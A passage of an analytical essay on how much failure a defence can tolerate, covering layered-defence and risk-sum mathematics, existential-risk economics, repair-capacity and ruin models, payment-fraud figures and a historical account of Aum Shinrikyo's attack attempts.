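Other assumptions in Lohn's model could move the answer in either direction. The model favours the defender by assuming that attackers do not share what they learn, and that a defender who catches one can identify and repair everything that attacker broke. But it also assumes that repairs made after one intrusion do not hinder other attackers, whereas in practice a patch shuts out everyone relying on the same flaw. The corrected figure of 22 layers therefore applies only to Lohn's example.

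The 4.1% chance of a breach also covers only one round of 100,000 campaigns. If the same number arrive every year, that risk recurs, and the chance of a breach within a century is about 98%. That might be acceptable if the harm were recoverable, but when it is irreversible, a fixed number of layers only delays a breach, and the defence has to keep improving to last.

### When the yearly risks have a finite sum

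Let r be the chance that the first irreversible failure happens in a given year, if none has happened before. The chance of surviving forever is the product of (1 − r) over all future years. If no year brings certain failure, this product is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite number.

The chance of surviving a year with risk r is 1 − r, which is never larger than e^(−r). The chance of surviving every year is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the yearly risks eventually become so small that 1 − r and e^(−r) are almost equal, and some chance of survival remains. The years do not have to be independent, because each r is the risk given that civilisation, or whatever the defence protects, has lasted until then.

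If the yearly risk of failure starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the risks (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on) add up to 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. The chance of surviving for ever is then about e^(−0.1), or 90%, even if the attacks never stop.

This assumes the number of attempts stays the same. When p is small, the yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts times p, so growth in attempts cancels some of the improvement. In every case in the next table, p falls by a tenth each year, and only the growth in attempts differs.

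| Yearly growth in attempts | Yearly change in risk | Survival for 100 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | −5.5% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | −1% | 53% | 37% |
| 12% | +0.8% | 22% | 0% |

The boundary is at 11.1% annual growth in attempts, where the two trends cancel and the risk stays at 1% indefinitely. Near this boundary, a small error in estimating either trend can reverse the conclusion. A forecaster who expected attempts to grow by 10% a year when they actually grew by 12% would wrongly conclude that permanent survival was possible.

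*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) applied this reasoning to the last years of the Cold War. Its model has a starting probability of war and a factor by which that probability falls each year. If the factor is constant, the eventual probability of war is below 1, whatever the starting probability. The eventual probability is 1 if there is no reduction, or if the proportional reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate.

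That last case is easy to overlook because the risk falls every year. Suppose the first yearly cut is 10%, the next 9%, the next 8.1%, and so on, each nine-tenths the size of the one before. The yearly risk then levels off at about 36% of its starting value. A 1% risk never falls below about 0.36%, so failure is eventually certain. Most safety programmes might be expected to follow a similar pattern once the easy steps are done, with each measure achieving a little less than the last. Such measures may therefore not be enough, even if people never stop working on them.

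Adding layers is one way to reduce risk at a constant rate. A defender who adds a layer with a q of 50% every ten years halves the yearly risk each decade, provided that attempts do not become more frequent and each new layer is independent of the old ones. If the defender adds such a layer only each time the age of the defence doubles (after one year, two years, four years and so on), the yearly risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so this schedule is only just too slow to prevent eventual failure.

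A risk that falls too slowly for its sum to be finite can still be tolerable over any practical period. If the risk is 1% in the first year and falls as 1/t, the cumulative failure probability takes about 10^30 years to reach 50%, far longer than any defence is planned to last. Conversely, a risk that starts at 5% and falls by 1% of its value each year has a finite sum, yet the chance of surviving for ever is below 1%. Whether the sum is finite determines only whether survival for ever is possible. A defender with a failure budget needs to know how large the sum is over the stated period. A 1% budget requires a sum of at most about 0.01, and the example with 90% survival has a sum about ten times that.

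### Growth that pays for safety

The algebra does not explain why the risk would fall, and the most developed explanation comes from economics. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a world in which technology keeps increasing the danger but also makes people richer, and richer people give up more of their income for safety.

The yearly risk in their main model is proportional to A^α × x^β. A is the level of technology, which also sets the most people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they do consume. The rest is given up for safety, through spending on things like pandemic detection or bans on profitable but risky technology. In their worked example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, the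 share consumed halves, and the overall risk halves too.

An ideal planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Early on, people are poor enough that extra consumption is worth more than extra safety, so the planner accepts all the new risk. Later, each additional unit of consumption adds less to wellbeing, and the future that a catastrophe would destroy is more valuable. The planner then gives up a growing share of consumption, and the risk starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar pattern that some economists expect for pollution.

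Whether the sum of the risks is finite depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the model measures with a number γ (higher means faster). If γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls exponentially and civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls only as 1/t, which is just too slow for the sum to be finite. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from macroeconomics.

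In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall around the middle of this century. This gives about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards. They chose the inputs partly to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% illustrates the mechanism and should not be read as an estimate of our prospects.

With the paper's parameters, the yearly risk eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak. The paper's "time of perils", a phrase from Carl Sagan, therefore lasts several centuries, during which the yearly risk is modest and slowly falling. The cumulative risk would use up a 1% failure budget within about a decade.

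They conclude that faster technological development usually makes long-term survival more likely, because it shortens the time spent at dangerous levels and brings forward the wealth that pays for safety. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The conclusion requires all technologies to speed up together, and it is weaker if the danger comes from the act of inventing, as in Bostrom's urn. In that case, making the same inventions sooner may leave the total risk unchanged, and stopping could lower it. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) maintain that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero, because stagnation is not safe once any dangerous technology exists.

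If β is no larger than α, however, the model implies that catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, because even devoting all the gains from growth to safety does not reduce the risk. In Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version, which used a somewhat different equation, averting an eventual catastrophe may also be impossible under some conditions. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of that version on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that survival depends crucially on two such parameters and that there is little empirical evidence for the equation in which they appear. The same is true of the newer equation. Economists have at least tried to measure γ, but nobody has a good way to measure how much safety the world will gain in 2300 from the last unit of consumption it sacrifices.

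### Whether the risk will fall far enough

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of our potential) will soon drop to a very low level. His paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) is mainly about how valuable it is to reduce this risk. He finds that people who believe the risk is high now can hardly call the value astronomical unless they also expect such a drop. If the risk stays at 20% per century, for example, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, and preventing a catastrophe in this one mostly postpones it.

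His version of the time of perils has a dangerous period of fixed length followed by a low but constant risk. Humanity still cannot survive for ever in this model, because a constant risk adds up without limit, but a later risk of 0.01% per century would give it about a million more years on average. Surviving the dangerous period is harder. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance is 64% if the period lasts two centuries, 11% if it lasts ten and about 1% if it lasts twenty.

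Thorstad's basic objection is that people who believe current risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He then examines three reasons to expect it to fall. One is that humanity will become wiser, and he thinks this argument lacks detail. For instance, greater international unity would make governments care about the whole world's safety and not just their own country's. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, unity could make existential safety at most about twenty times as important, and he thinks risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

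Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, and the total existential risk at one in six. Most of that total comes from human activity, especially engineered pathogens and AI systems with harmful goals, and Thorstad doubts that distance would protect much against those.

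He considers the Kuznets curve the best of the three arguments, but objects that risk in the 2020 model comes from consumption, when the most worrying risks come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that he was criticising an earlier draft and that the criticism doesn't undermine the current model. They seem to be right on this point, since in the current model technology raises the risk directly and the curve still turns down.

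Thorstad's other objection is harder to answer. The curve describes what an ideal planner would do for the whole world, while real governments have short election cycles and would each prefer that somebody else paid for global safety. Suppose the planner counts only 5% of the loss from a catastrophe, roughly as a country with 5% of the world's population might. Under the model's formulas, with all other parameters unchanged, the yearly risk then rises for about a century longer, to around 1.6%, and the chance of survival drops from 65% to roughly 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not report this case, and a single short-sighted planner is a crude approximation of two hundred governments. Still, the risk eventually falls exponentially in both cases, so a finite sum of risk does not by itself make survival likely.

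Thorstad returned to the arithmetic in a 2023 blog post, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If the risk is constant, it must be less than two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. Joe Benton, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to assuming a constant risk. He puts substantial probability on a short dangerous period, perhaps ten centuries, followed by a much longer and safer one, which he says space settlement or advanced AI could bring about. Because the future is so hard to predict, he finds it difficult to justify treating this outcome as extremely unlikely. Another commenter, Dan Keys, suggested dropping the constant rate and separately estimating humanity's chances of surviving the next thousand years and of lasting after that.

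Keys's framing seems better than a single average rate, because the two questions need different evidence. Thorstad accepts that a steeply falling risk would have much the same structure as a time of perils. He objects that people assign probabilities to such a future without arguing for it, and his later paper *High risk, low reward* still calls the hypothesis "questionable" and poorly supported. Benton's modesty about prediction is a fair reason not to rule out a safe future, but it gives no reason to think one is likely. It is equally a reason not to rule out rising risks.

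The disagreement matters less than it seems for someone working to a failure budget. Benton needs only a reasonable chance that humanity gets through the dangerous period, because the long future afterwards makes even small improvements in that chance valuable. But a defender who wants to keep the total risk within 1% needs the dangerous period to be safe too. If the risk this century is anywhere near 20%, it already exceeds the budget, however safe later centuries are.

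Thorstad's 2022 paper sets aside the possibility that risk falls rapidly because AI puts civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other danger. One reader, commenting on a summary of the later paper by Harris, called this omission very unsatisfactory, because he thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another replied that an aligned, godlike AI that fixes everything for ever is a popular idea in a few subcultures but severely unproven. Such an AI would be the most complete form of Bostrom's preventive policing. It might reduce the risk from everyone else almost to zero, but a flaw in its goals could do harm as irreversible as the attacks it prevented.

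## Recoverable harm: comparing the damage rate with the repair rate

A defence against repairable harm can fail every day for ever and still be good enough, as long as repairs keep up with the damage. Judging such a defence therefore requires knowing how many attacks succeed, how much harm each one does, and how quickly people can undo it.

### Relying on repair

In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compares two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, for example by banning a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them, for example by having an industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases. Wildavsky thinks resilience is the worse strategy only when people know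 what will go wrong, when, how and how much, and act on that knowledge.

Martin Katzman, reviewing the book for the Cato Journal in *Book Reviews* (1988), mostly agreed but thought that good risk management needs both anticipation and a general capacity to respond to emergencies. He recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and the general capacity for unfamiliar ones. His advice may not help with an unfamiliar technology whose failures are irreversible, because a general emergency capacity may be the only preparation possible and still be useless.

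Wildavsky had recognised this limit ten years earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) finds approaches based on resilience and on risk analysis comparably suitable for such threats, which gives no reason to prefer resilience.

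Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They doubt that anyone can reliably identify AI's risks before people start using it, so they want policy to centre on resilience. By this they mean making harm less severe when it occurs and less likely when a shock arrives, such as a sudden improvement in attackers' abilities.

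The main example in Narayanan and Kapoor's later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), is the computer worm. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and the response that worked was better software, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, with no need to restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that AI could now put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

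Computer networks suit this argument because people could repair most of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the same analysis applies to biological attacks, for which they recommend screening synthetic biology orders and tracking dangerous materials. These seem like good measures, but they work by stopping attempts, and the deaths from a successful attack are irreversible. Screening therefore has to meet the failure budget for irreversible harm, even though it appears on a list of resilience measures.

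### The damage-against-repair test

Suppose that attackers make a attempts per day, each gets through with probability p, and each success takes w hours of work to repair. Successful attacks then add a × p × w hours of repair work per day on average. If the defenders can do C hours of repair work per day, they can keep up only if

a × p × w < C

The ratio of the left side to the right is the *load* on the repairers. With 10,000 attempts a day and a p of 1%, there are 100 successes a day. If each takes 20 hours to repair, they require 2,000 hours of work, so a capacity of 2,500 hours gives a load of 80%. If the harm were irreversible, the same 1% would be far too high, because the chance of a day without a success is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^-44.

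These defenders can tolerate a p of at most 2,500/(10,000 × 20), or 1.25%, whether they have to hold out for a day or a century. If the harm were irreversible and the failure budget were 1%, the limit would be one in a million for one day and about one in 3.7 billion for ten years.

At a p of 1.3% the work rises to 2,600 hours a day and the backlog grows by 100 hours a day indefinitely. After a year, a new victim has to wait about two weeks for help. The defenders would see the backlog growing and could stop the growth by adding 5% to their capacity, but defenders against irreversible harm get no such warning.

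The test is also easier to apply than a failure budget because it uses the number of attempts and the failure rate only as a product, a × p, which is the number of successful attacks per day. Defenders can count those without knowing how many attackers exist or how often they try, as long as they notice the successes.

If attempts rise tenfold, however, the defenders need ten times the capacity, a tenth of the repair time or a tenth of the failure rate. An extra independent layer that lets through one attempt in ten would reduce the failure rate by that much, so prevention is still useful when harm is repairable. Repairs can also make later attacks less likely to succeed. In his 2025 review of arguments about cyber conflict, Lohn notes that defenders quickly share what they learn about a flaw or technique, often automatically. If one victim's repair protects a thousand others, counting every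 successful attack as a separate repair overstates the work.

### How much of the time a system works

For a single system, the counterpart of the load is *availability*, the share of time that the system works:

availability = uptime / (uptime + repair time)

Uptime here is the average time between the end of one repair and the next successful attack, and repair time is how long the system is then out of action.

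In an illustrative case, a hospital faces ten attempted attacks a day with ransomware, software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. If p is one in 10,000, an attack succeeds about once every 1,000 days. If the hospital needs ten days to restore its computers, they are available 1,000/1,010 of the time, or 99.0%. If attempts rise tenfold, availability falls to 90.9%. Better backups that cut the recovery time to one day would bring it back to 99.0%, with no change in the failure rate.

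Availability does not fall as the period gets longer. The original hospital has about a 3% chance of going ten years without a successful attack, but its computers can still be available 99% of the time over those ten years.

The same average availability of 99% can involve very different amounts of harm. It could mean a ten-day outage about every three years, or a quarter of an hour every day. Staff might manage the short outages using paper records but still lose patients during the long one. The formula also uses a fixed recovery time. If an attack hits fifty hospitals at once and they all call the same few specialists, each will probably wait much longer for help, while the others are least able to take its patients.

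### Layers that defenders keep repairing

Lohn's 2019 paper applies the comparison of rates to layered defences. An attacker takes a time τ_F to find the next layer and τ_B to break it. The defender takes τ_D to detect a broken layer and τ_R to repair it. With n_B layers broken, the number changes at the rate

dn_B/dt = 1/(τ_F + τ_B) − n_B/(τ_D + τ_R)

The first term is the rate at which the attacker breaks layers, and the second is the rate at which the defender restores them. They are equal when

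n_B = (τ_D + τ_R)/(τ_F + τ_B)

Under Lohn's condition, the number of layers must exceed the time the defender takes to find and fix a break divided by the time the attacker takes to make one. If the attacker needs two days per layer and the defender needs 20, ten layers will be broken in the long run. Starting with every layer intact, about six are broken after 20 days and 9.5 after 60. Eleven layers satisfy the condition, even though the defender is ten times slower than the attacker and every layer can be broken.

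Ten is only an average, though, and eleven layers leave very little room for variation. Suppose breaks happen at random moments but at the same average rate. Erlang's loss formula, which engineers use to work out how often all the lines of a telephone exchange are busy, then gives the share of time that all n layers are broken at once. With A as the ratio of the two times, it is

(A^n/n!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^n/n!)

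With A at 10, eleven layers are all broken 16% of the time. Seventeen layers reduce this to about 1.3%, and twenty to 0.2%. A defender whose losses can be repaired might accept one of these figures, but none is low enough for long if an attacker can do irreversible harm in a single moment when every layer is down.

A hundred attackers break layers a hundred times as fast as one, so the number of layers required rises from just over ten to just over 1,000. Lohn calls this "whack-a-mole" untenable for organisations that face many threats, unless they can slow attackers down a lot and repair very quickly. In the example, the defender could still manage with just over ten layers by cutting the time to find and fix a break from 20 days to about five hours. Defence looks feasible in Lohn's other models because the required number of layers grows only logarithmically, which is not the case in this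 model.

The equation also favours the defender because Lohn sets no limit on how many layers can be repaired at once. Since each broken layer gives the defender another chance to notice the intrusion, the repair term grows with the number of broken layers. That number therefore always levels off. A team that could repair only one layer at a time, taking 20 days for each, would never catch up with an attacker who breaks one every two days.

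### When bad luck exhausts the reserves

Repair capacity has to exceed average damage, but even then, several large losses close together can use up a defender's reserves. Insurers have the same problem. Premiums come in steadily and claims come in at random, so a company can fail even though its premiums exceed its claims in the long run.

The standard model of recoverable harm is the Cramér–Lundberg model, named after the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg and the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér. In the version used here, repair takes the place of insurance premiums. Losses occur independently at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so small losses are more common than large ones. On average, repair exceeds damage by a proportion θ, and the defender starts with reserves u. We can derive the chance of eventual ruin in steps.

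1. The chance that the reserves ever fall below their starting level is 1/(1 + θ), the ratio of average damage to average repair.
2. When they do fall below it, the size of the drop is again exponential with average m, because an exponential distribution has no memory of how much of a loss has already occurred.
3. From this new low the situation repeats itself, with the same chance of a further low. The total drop, if there is one, is therefore exponential with average m(1 + θ)/θ.
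4. Ruin occurs if the total drop exceeds u, which has probability

(1/(1 + θ)) × e^(−θu/((1 + θ)m))

The defenders with an 80% load have 2,500 hours of repair capacity for 2,000 hours of damage, so θ is 25%. Their chance of eventual ruin is 0.8 × e^(−1), or 29%, with reserves of five average losses, and 0.8 × e^(−4), or about 1.5%, with reserves of twenty. If repair capacity exceeded damage by only 5%, reserves of twenty average losses would leave a 37% chance of ruin.

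These figures assume that the defender can save unused capacity without limit. A defender who survives the early years then builds up a growing reserve, so ruin becomes less and less likely. This can happen with money, but repairers cannot save unused working time for later. Their reserve is better understood as the largest backlog the organisation can carry before it has to close, so it has a fixed maximum.

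With such a ceiling, ruin is eventually certain, as it is with a constant failure rate and irreversible harm, so the useful figure is how long it takes. For θ = 25%, if reserves start at their ceiling of b average losses, the same model gives an average of 25e^(0.2b) − 24 − 4b losses before they run out. The table applies this to the defenders who face 100 successful attacks a day, each requiring an average of 20 hours of work.

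| Reserves, in average losses | Reserves, in hours of repair work | Chance of ever running out, if reserves can grow | Average time until they run out, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 29% | 6 hours |
| 10 | 200 | 11% | 29 hours |
| 20 | 400 | 1.5% | 13 days |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 15 years |

A reserve of 400 hours lasts about two weeks in the fourth column, although it looks safe in the third. A reserve of 1,000 hours, less than half a day's capacity, lasts 15 years on average. Once reserves are large enough, each additional 100 hours multiplies the time by about 2.7, much as an extra layer multiplies the number of attempts a defence can withstand.

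This result depends on the losses being small and separate. Suppose the same 100 successes a day come from one campaign that hits about 100 systems together. The load is still 80%, but the average loss is now 2,000 hours, so reserves of 1,000 hours cover only half of an average loss. They run out after an average of 1.6 days instead of 15 years. Two defenders with the same average daily damage and repair capacity, and therefore the same load, can have reserves that last for very different lengths of time.

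Defenders who run out of reserves can still catch up later if some customers only have to wait longer. But if a hospital closes for good or a company goes bankrupt as a result, repairable losses have added up to an irreversible one, and a failure budget should include the chance of that happening.

### Payment fraud

Banks and card companies routinely tolerate successful attacks. The euro area recorded about nine million fraudulent transactions worth €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, or roughly 49,000 a day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). For the whole of 2024, the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank (2025) put fraud across the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The total had risen from €3.5 billion in 2023, but the rate was stable. Losses at that rate do not threaten a payment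 system, even if they continue indefinitely.

In the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, a banking trade body, the figures for cards issued in Britain show why counting successes can mislead.

| Fraud on UK-issued cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1.82 million | 3.78 million |
| Losses | £618 million | £595 million |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |
| Fraud-to-turnover ratio (presumably per cent) | 0.084 | 0.057 |

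A safeguard that attackers regularly beat can still help by reducing what they gain each time. The number of successful frauds more than doubled, but total losses fell slightly and became a smaller share of spending, so the average loss fell. UK Finance partly credits one-time passcodes and related checks for this drop, even though criminals still trick customers into revealing the codes.

In 2025, by the industry's own figures, banks stopped 70p in every £1 of attempted fraud on transactions the account holder had not authorised, and the other 30p got through. This is a share of value, not of attempts, so p is not exactly 30%, but a failure rate anywhere near that would be intolerable in a defence against irreversible harm.

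The British card ratio is nearly thirty times the European rate of 0.002%, but this does not show that British defences are worse. The European figure covers all payments, including credit transfers, which average €6,100 in the euro area, so its denominator is much larger.

Whether fraud is recoverable also depends on whose loss is counted. Across the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, mainly because criminals had tricked them into making the payments. Britain requires banks to reimburse many victims of such deception, and customers got back 88% of the losses covered in the rules' first year. Reimbursement repairs the customer's finances by moving the loss to a bank, but the criminals keep the money. UK Finance also reports damage to victims' mental health, which a refund may not undo.

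Repair cannot start until somebody notices the harm. UK Finance says victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded. Losses from all frauds in which customers authorised the payment rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Some of that money left their accounts long before 2025, so a low rate of reported fraud this year could partly reflect fraud that nobody has discovered yet.

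### Irreversible harm inside repairable attacks

An attack whose damage is mostly repairable can still do irreversible harm. For example, a patient may die during the week a hospital takes to restore its computers. If h is the chance that a successful attack does irreversible harm, the failure rate for that harm is p × h, and this rate needs its own budget.

Suppose the defenders who suffer 100 successful attacks a day face only a one-in-a-million chance (h) of irreversible harm from each. They pass the repair test with 20% of their capacity to spare, but they use up a 1% failure budget for irreversible harm in about 100 days. For that budget to last ten years, h would have to be about one in 36 million.

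Limiting what a successful attack can do would help with this, whereas more repair staff would not. Lohn points out that defenders can often set such limits themselves. They keep secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots, and they keep nuclear weapons off the open internet. AI may help them find overlooked risks in complicated systems, but it could also remove some existing limits. Lohn's example is a self-driving car without a steering wheel, which nobody could switch to manual control after an attack. Even where manual controls remain, people may lose the skill to use them.

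## How many attackers and attempts there are

The tolerable failure rate for irreversible harm is roughly the failure budget divided by the number of attempts, N, so much of the disagreement about whether defence can work is about how large N is. Nobody can count future attacks, but we can separately examine the four quantities that determine N: how many people have the means to attack, how many of them want to, how many attempts each one makes, and how many attempts people abandon because success looks unlikely.

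### People with both the means and the motive

Sotos uses 179,765 biomedical authors as a proxy for people with the means to attack. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is the people with the motive, whom he puts at more than one person in a million. An attacker needs both. If each biomedical author has a one-in-a-million chance of having the motive, the expected number of attackers among them is 0.18, and there is an 84% chance that there are none. Bostrom's figure of 8,000 attackers applies only if everybody in the world has the means.

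The biologist Kevin Esvelt argued in 2022 that thousands of people may become able to release pandemics. Suppose that 10,000 people acquire this ability and that a new 10,000 replace them every decade. If one in a million of them is motivated to use it, the expected number of attackers over a century is 0.1, and if one in 10,000 is, the expected number is ten. Nobody has measured how common this motive is among people with advanced training in biology, so even a perfect count of capable people would leave N very uncertain.

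Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity, at least in the near to medium term. They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate everyone. But this would currently be much harder for one person than for a group, and the members of a group would usually all have to share the motive. Few ideologies could unite people around ending the world. The three they find most plausible are the belief that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, an environmentalism so extreme that it wants humanity gone, and a philosophy that puts reducing suffering above everything else. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the last of these.

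This argument weakens if one person can do what used to take a group. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe this trend in biotechnology, where student teams now do work that only experienced laboratory staff could do several years earlier. Some of the experts they cite think technical obstacles will persist, while others consider the danger almost certain. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists might be capable of making a humanity-ending microbe "at some point in the not-too-distant future", which is hard to reconcile with their reassuring conclusion unless the medium term is short.

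They also describe attackers who need much less skill. A terrorist could contribute to a catastrophe without building any weapon, for example by sabotaging a mission to deflect an asteroid. Many more people could attempt this, but it would end civilisation only if an asteroid was already on its way and nobody had time to launch a second mission. Adding such people to N without also lowering p would greatly exaggerate the risk.

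Means and motive may also be related. A group can recruit skilled people who had no wish to harm anyone when they joined, which makes the overlap between means and motive larger than chance would produce. But *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests that cult-like organisations may be the least suited to making biological weapons, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is evidence for both effects.

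### A short and incomplete record

Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. These were Aum's attempt and the anthrax letters sent to American media and politicians in 2001. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior public figures and political scientists had predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Those deadlines had passed well before the review appeared, about 25 years after Aum was active.

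The small number of known cases is a reason to distrust forecasts of very frequent attempts, but it is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. A yearly risk above about 11% would have given us less than a 5% chance of going 25 years without an attack that ends civilisation, so we can rule out a risk that high with reasonable confidence. A yearly risk of 1% would have given us a 78% chance, so the record is only weak evidence against it, although it would use up a 1% failure budget in a year. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that if terrorists had ever succeeded in killing everyone, nobody would be alive to study the case.

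Incident databases also miss attempts that nobody notices. A database compiled in 1991 could not have included the 20 to 40 biological releases that Aum carried out in Tokyo in 1990, because nobody outside the group knew about them.

### What Aum Shinrikyo attempted

The most detailed account of these attempts comes from interviews and correspondence with former members, some on death row. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese second edition of a 2011 study, describe how a yoga school turned into a group that tried to bring about the apocalypse. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, ran for parliament with 24 followers in February 1990 and received 1,783 votes. He then ordered his followers to obtain biological weapons.

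| Period | Weapon | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–July 1990 | Botulinum toxin | 20–40 releases | Nobody harmed, nobody noticed |
| May–July 1993 | Anthrax, from a building in Tokyo | Number unknown | Nobody harmed, but neighbours complained of the smell |
| July–August 1993 | Anthrax, from trucks | Probably 10–20 releases | Nobody harmed |
| November 1993–May 1994 | Sarin, against individuals | 3 attacks | All failed |
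| June 1994 | Sarin, in the city of Matsumoto | 1 attack | 8 people killed |
| September 1994–January 1995 | Mostly the nerve agent VX, against individuals | 6 attacks | 1 person killed, at least 2 injured |
| March 1995 | Sarin, in the Tokyo subway | 1 attack | 13 people killed, thousands injured |

The table leaves out a few smaller attempts, including a botulinum release at a Tokyo station five days before the subway attack and several cyanide attempts after it.

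Aum's biological attacks probably failed because the material was harmless from the start. One member fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned and showed no sign of illness. The group found the results of its tests on mice ambiguous, and the man in charge blamed the sprayers for the failures. The sprayers were certainly bad, because Aum insisted on building its own equipment, which leaked, clogged and caught fire. A truck burned during one attack, as one of its builders had warned it would, and one of the attackers was badly poisoned.

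Danzig and colleagues trace many of these failures to secrecy. Asahara's inner circle did most of the work itself, so the group was limited to people it trusted, even when they lacked the skills it needed. The head of the biological programme had trained in virology but worked with bacteria. He kept his position partly because of his religious standing and his success at raising money. Aum did learn from some of its mistakes. It moved from biological to chemical weapons, and its second sarin truck was much better than its first.

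The number of attempts depends on what we count. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and one of the attackers, told the researchers that the 1990 releases could be counted as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series of attacks, or as no attacks, since the substance wasn't botulinum toxin. He preferred to count repeated use of the same weapon against the same target as one attack. By that rule, his list contains 12 chemical attacks. Two of them, in Matsumoto and Tokyo, killed several people, which is a success rate of 17%. Adding at least 30 biological releases brings the rate below 5%. Neither count is wrong, since both include the same two successes, but an estimate that takes p from one and N from the other could be several times too high or too low.

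The Matsumoto attack is also hard to classify as a success or a failure. Aum aimed it at judges who were about to decide a case against the group, but the judges survived and eight other people died.

### Why the group was free to try again

Most of the biological releases gave the police nothing to investigate. But Aum left plenty of evidence of other crimes. In November 1989 its members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer representing families who opposed the group, and his wife and one-year-old son. An Aum badge turned up at the scene. When the police came to question the group 16 days after the murders, Asahara had already left for Germany with several of the killers.

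In October 1990 the police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the group was preparing to make chemical weapons on the land. The group expected a raid, removed its equipment and did not restart its biological programme until 1992. The arrests interrupted the attacks for longer than any of the group's technical failures did.

The police got another chance in 1993, when neighbours complained about the smell during the anthrax releases in Tokyo. According to Bleek, officers visited and took samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack almost two years later. Aum moved the work to its compound near Mount Fuji.

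After the Matsumoto attack, the local police concentrated on a resident as their main suspect, which *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* says held back other explanations. But within a month, the same force had traced purchases of raw materials for sarin to one of Aum's front companies, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). In the autumn, tests on soil from outside Aum's Mount Fuji compound showed that sarin had been made there. Japan had no law against making poison gas, however, so the police needed evidence of a specific murder, assault or kidnapping. They eventually found a fingerprint that linked an Aum member to a kidnapping, and planned a raid for 22 March 1995. Aum found out and attacked the subway on 20 March.

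Takashi Kakimi became head of the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau in September 1993. He told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not then recognise Aum as dangerous and were "completely behind". The Los Angeles Times (2001) quoted Naofumi Miyasaki of Japan's National Defense Academy as saying that the government had overlooked the group's weapons for more than five years. Danzig and colleagues also blame a fragmented police force, the wide freedom that Japan gave religious groups and a lack of concern about terrorism at the time.

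### What capture does to the count

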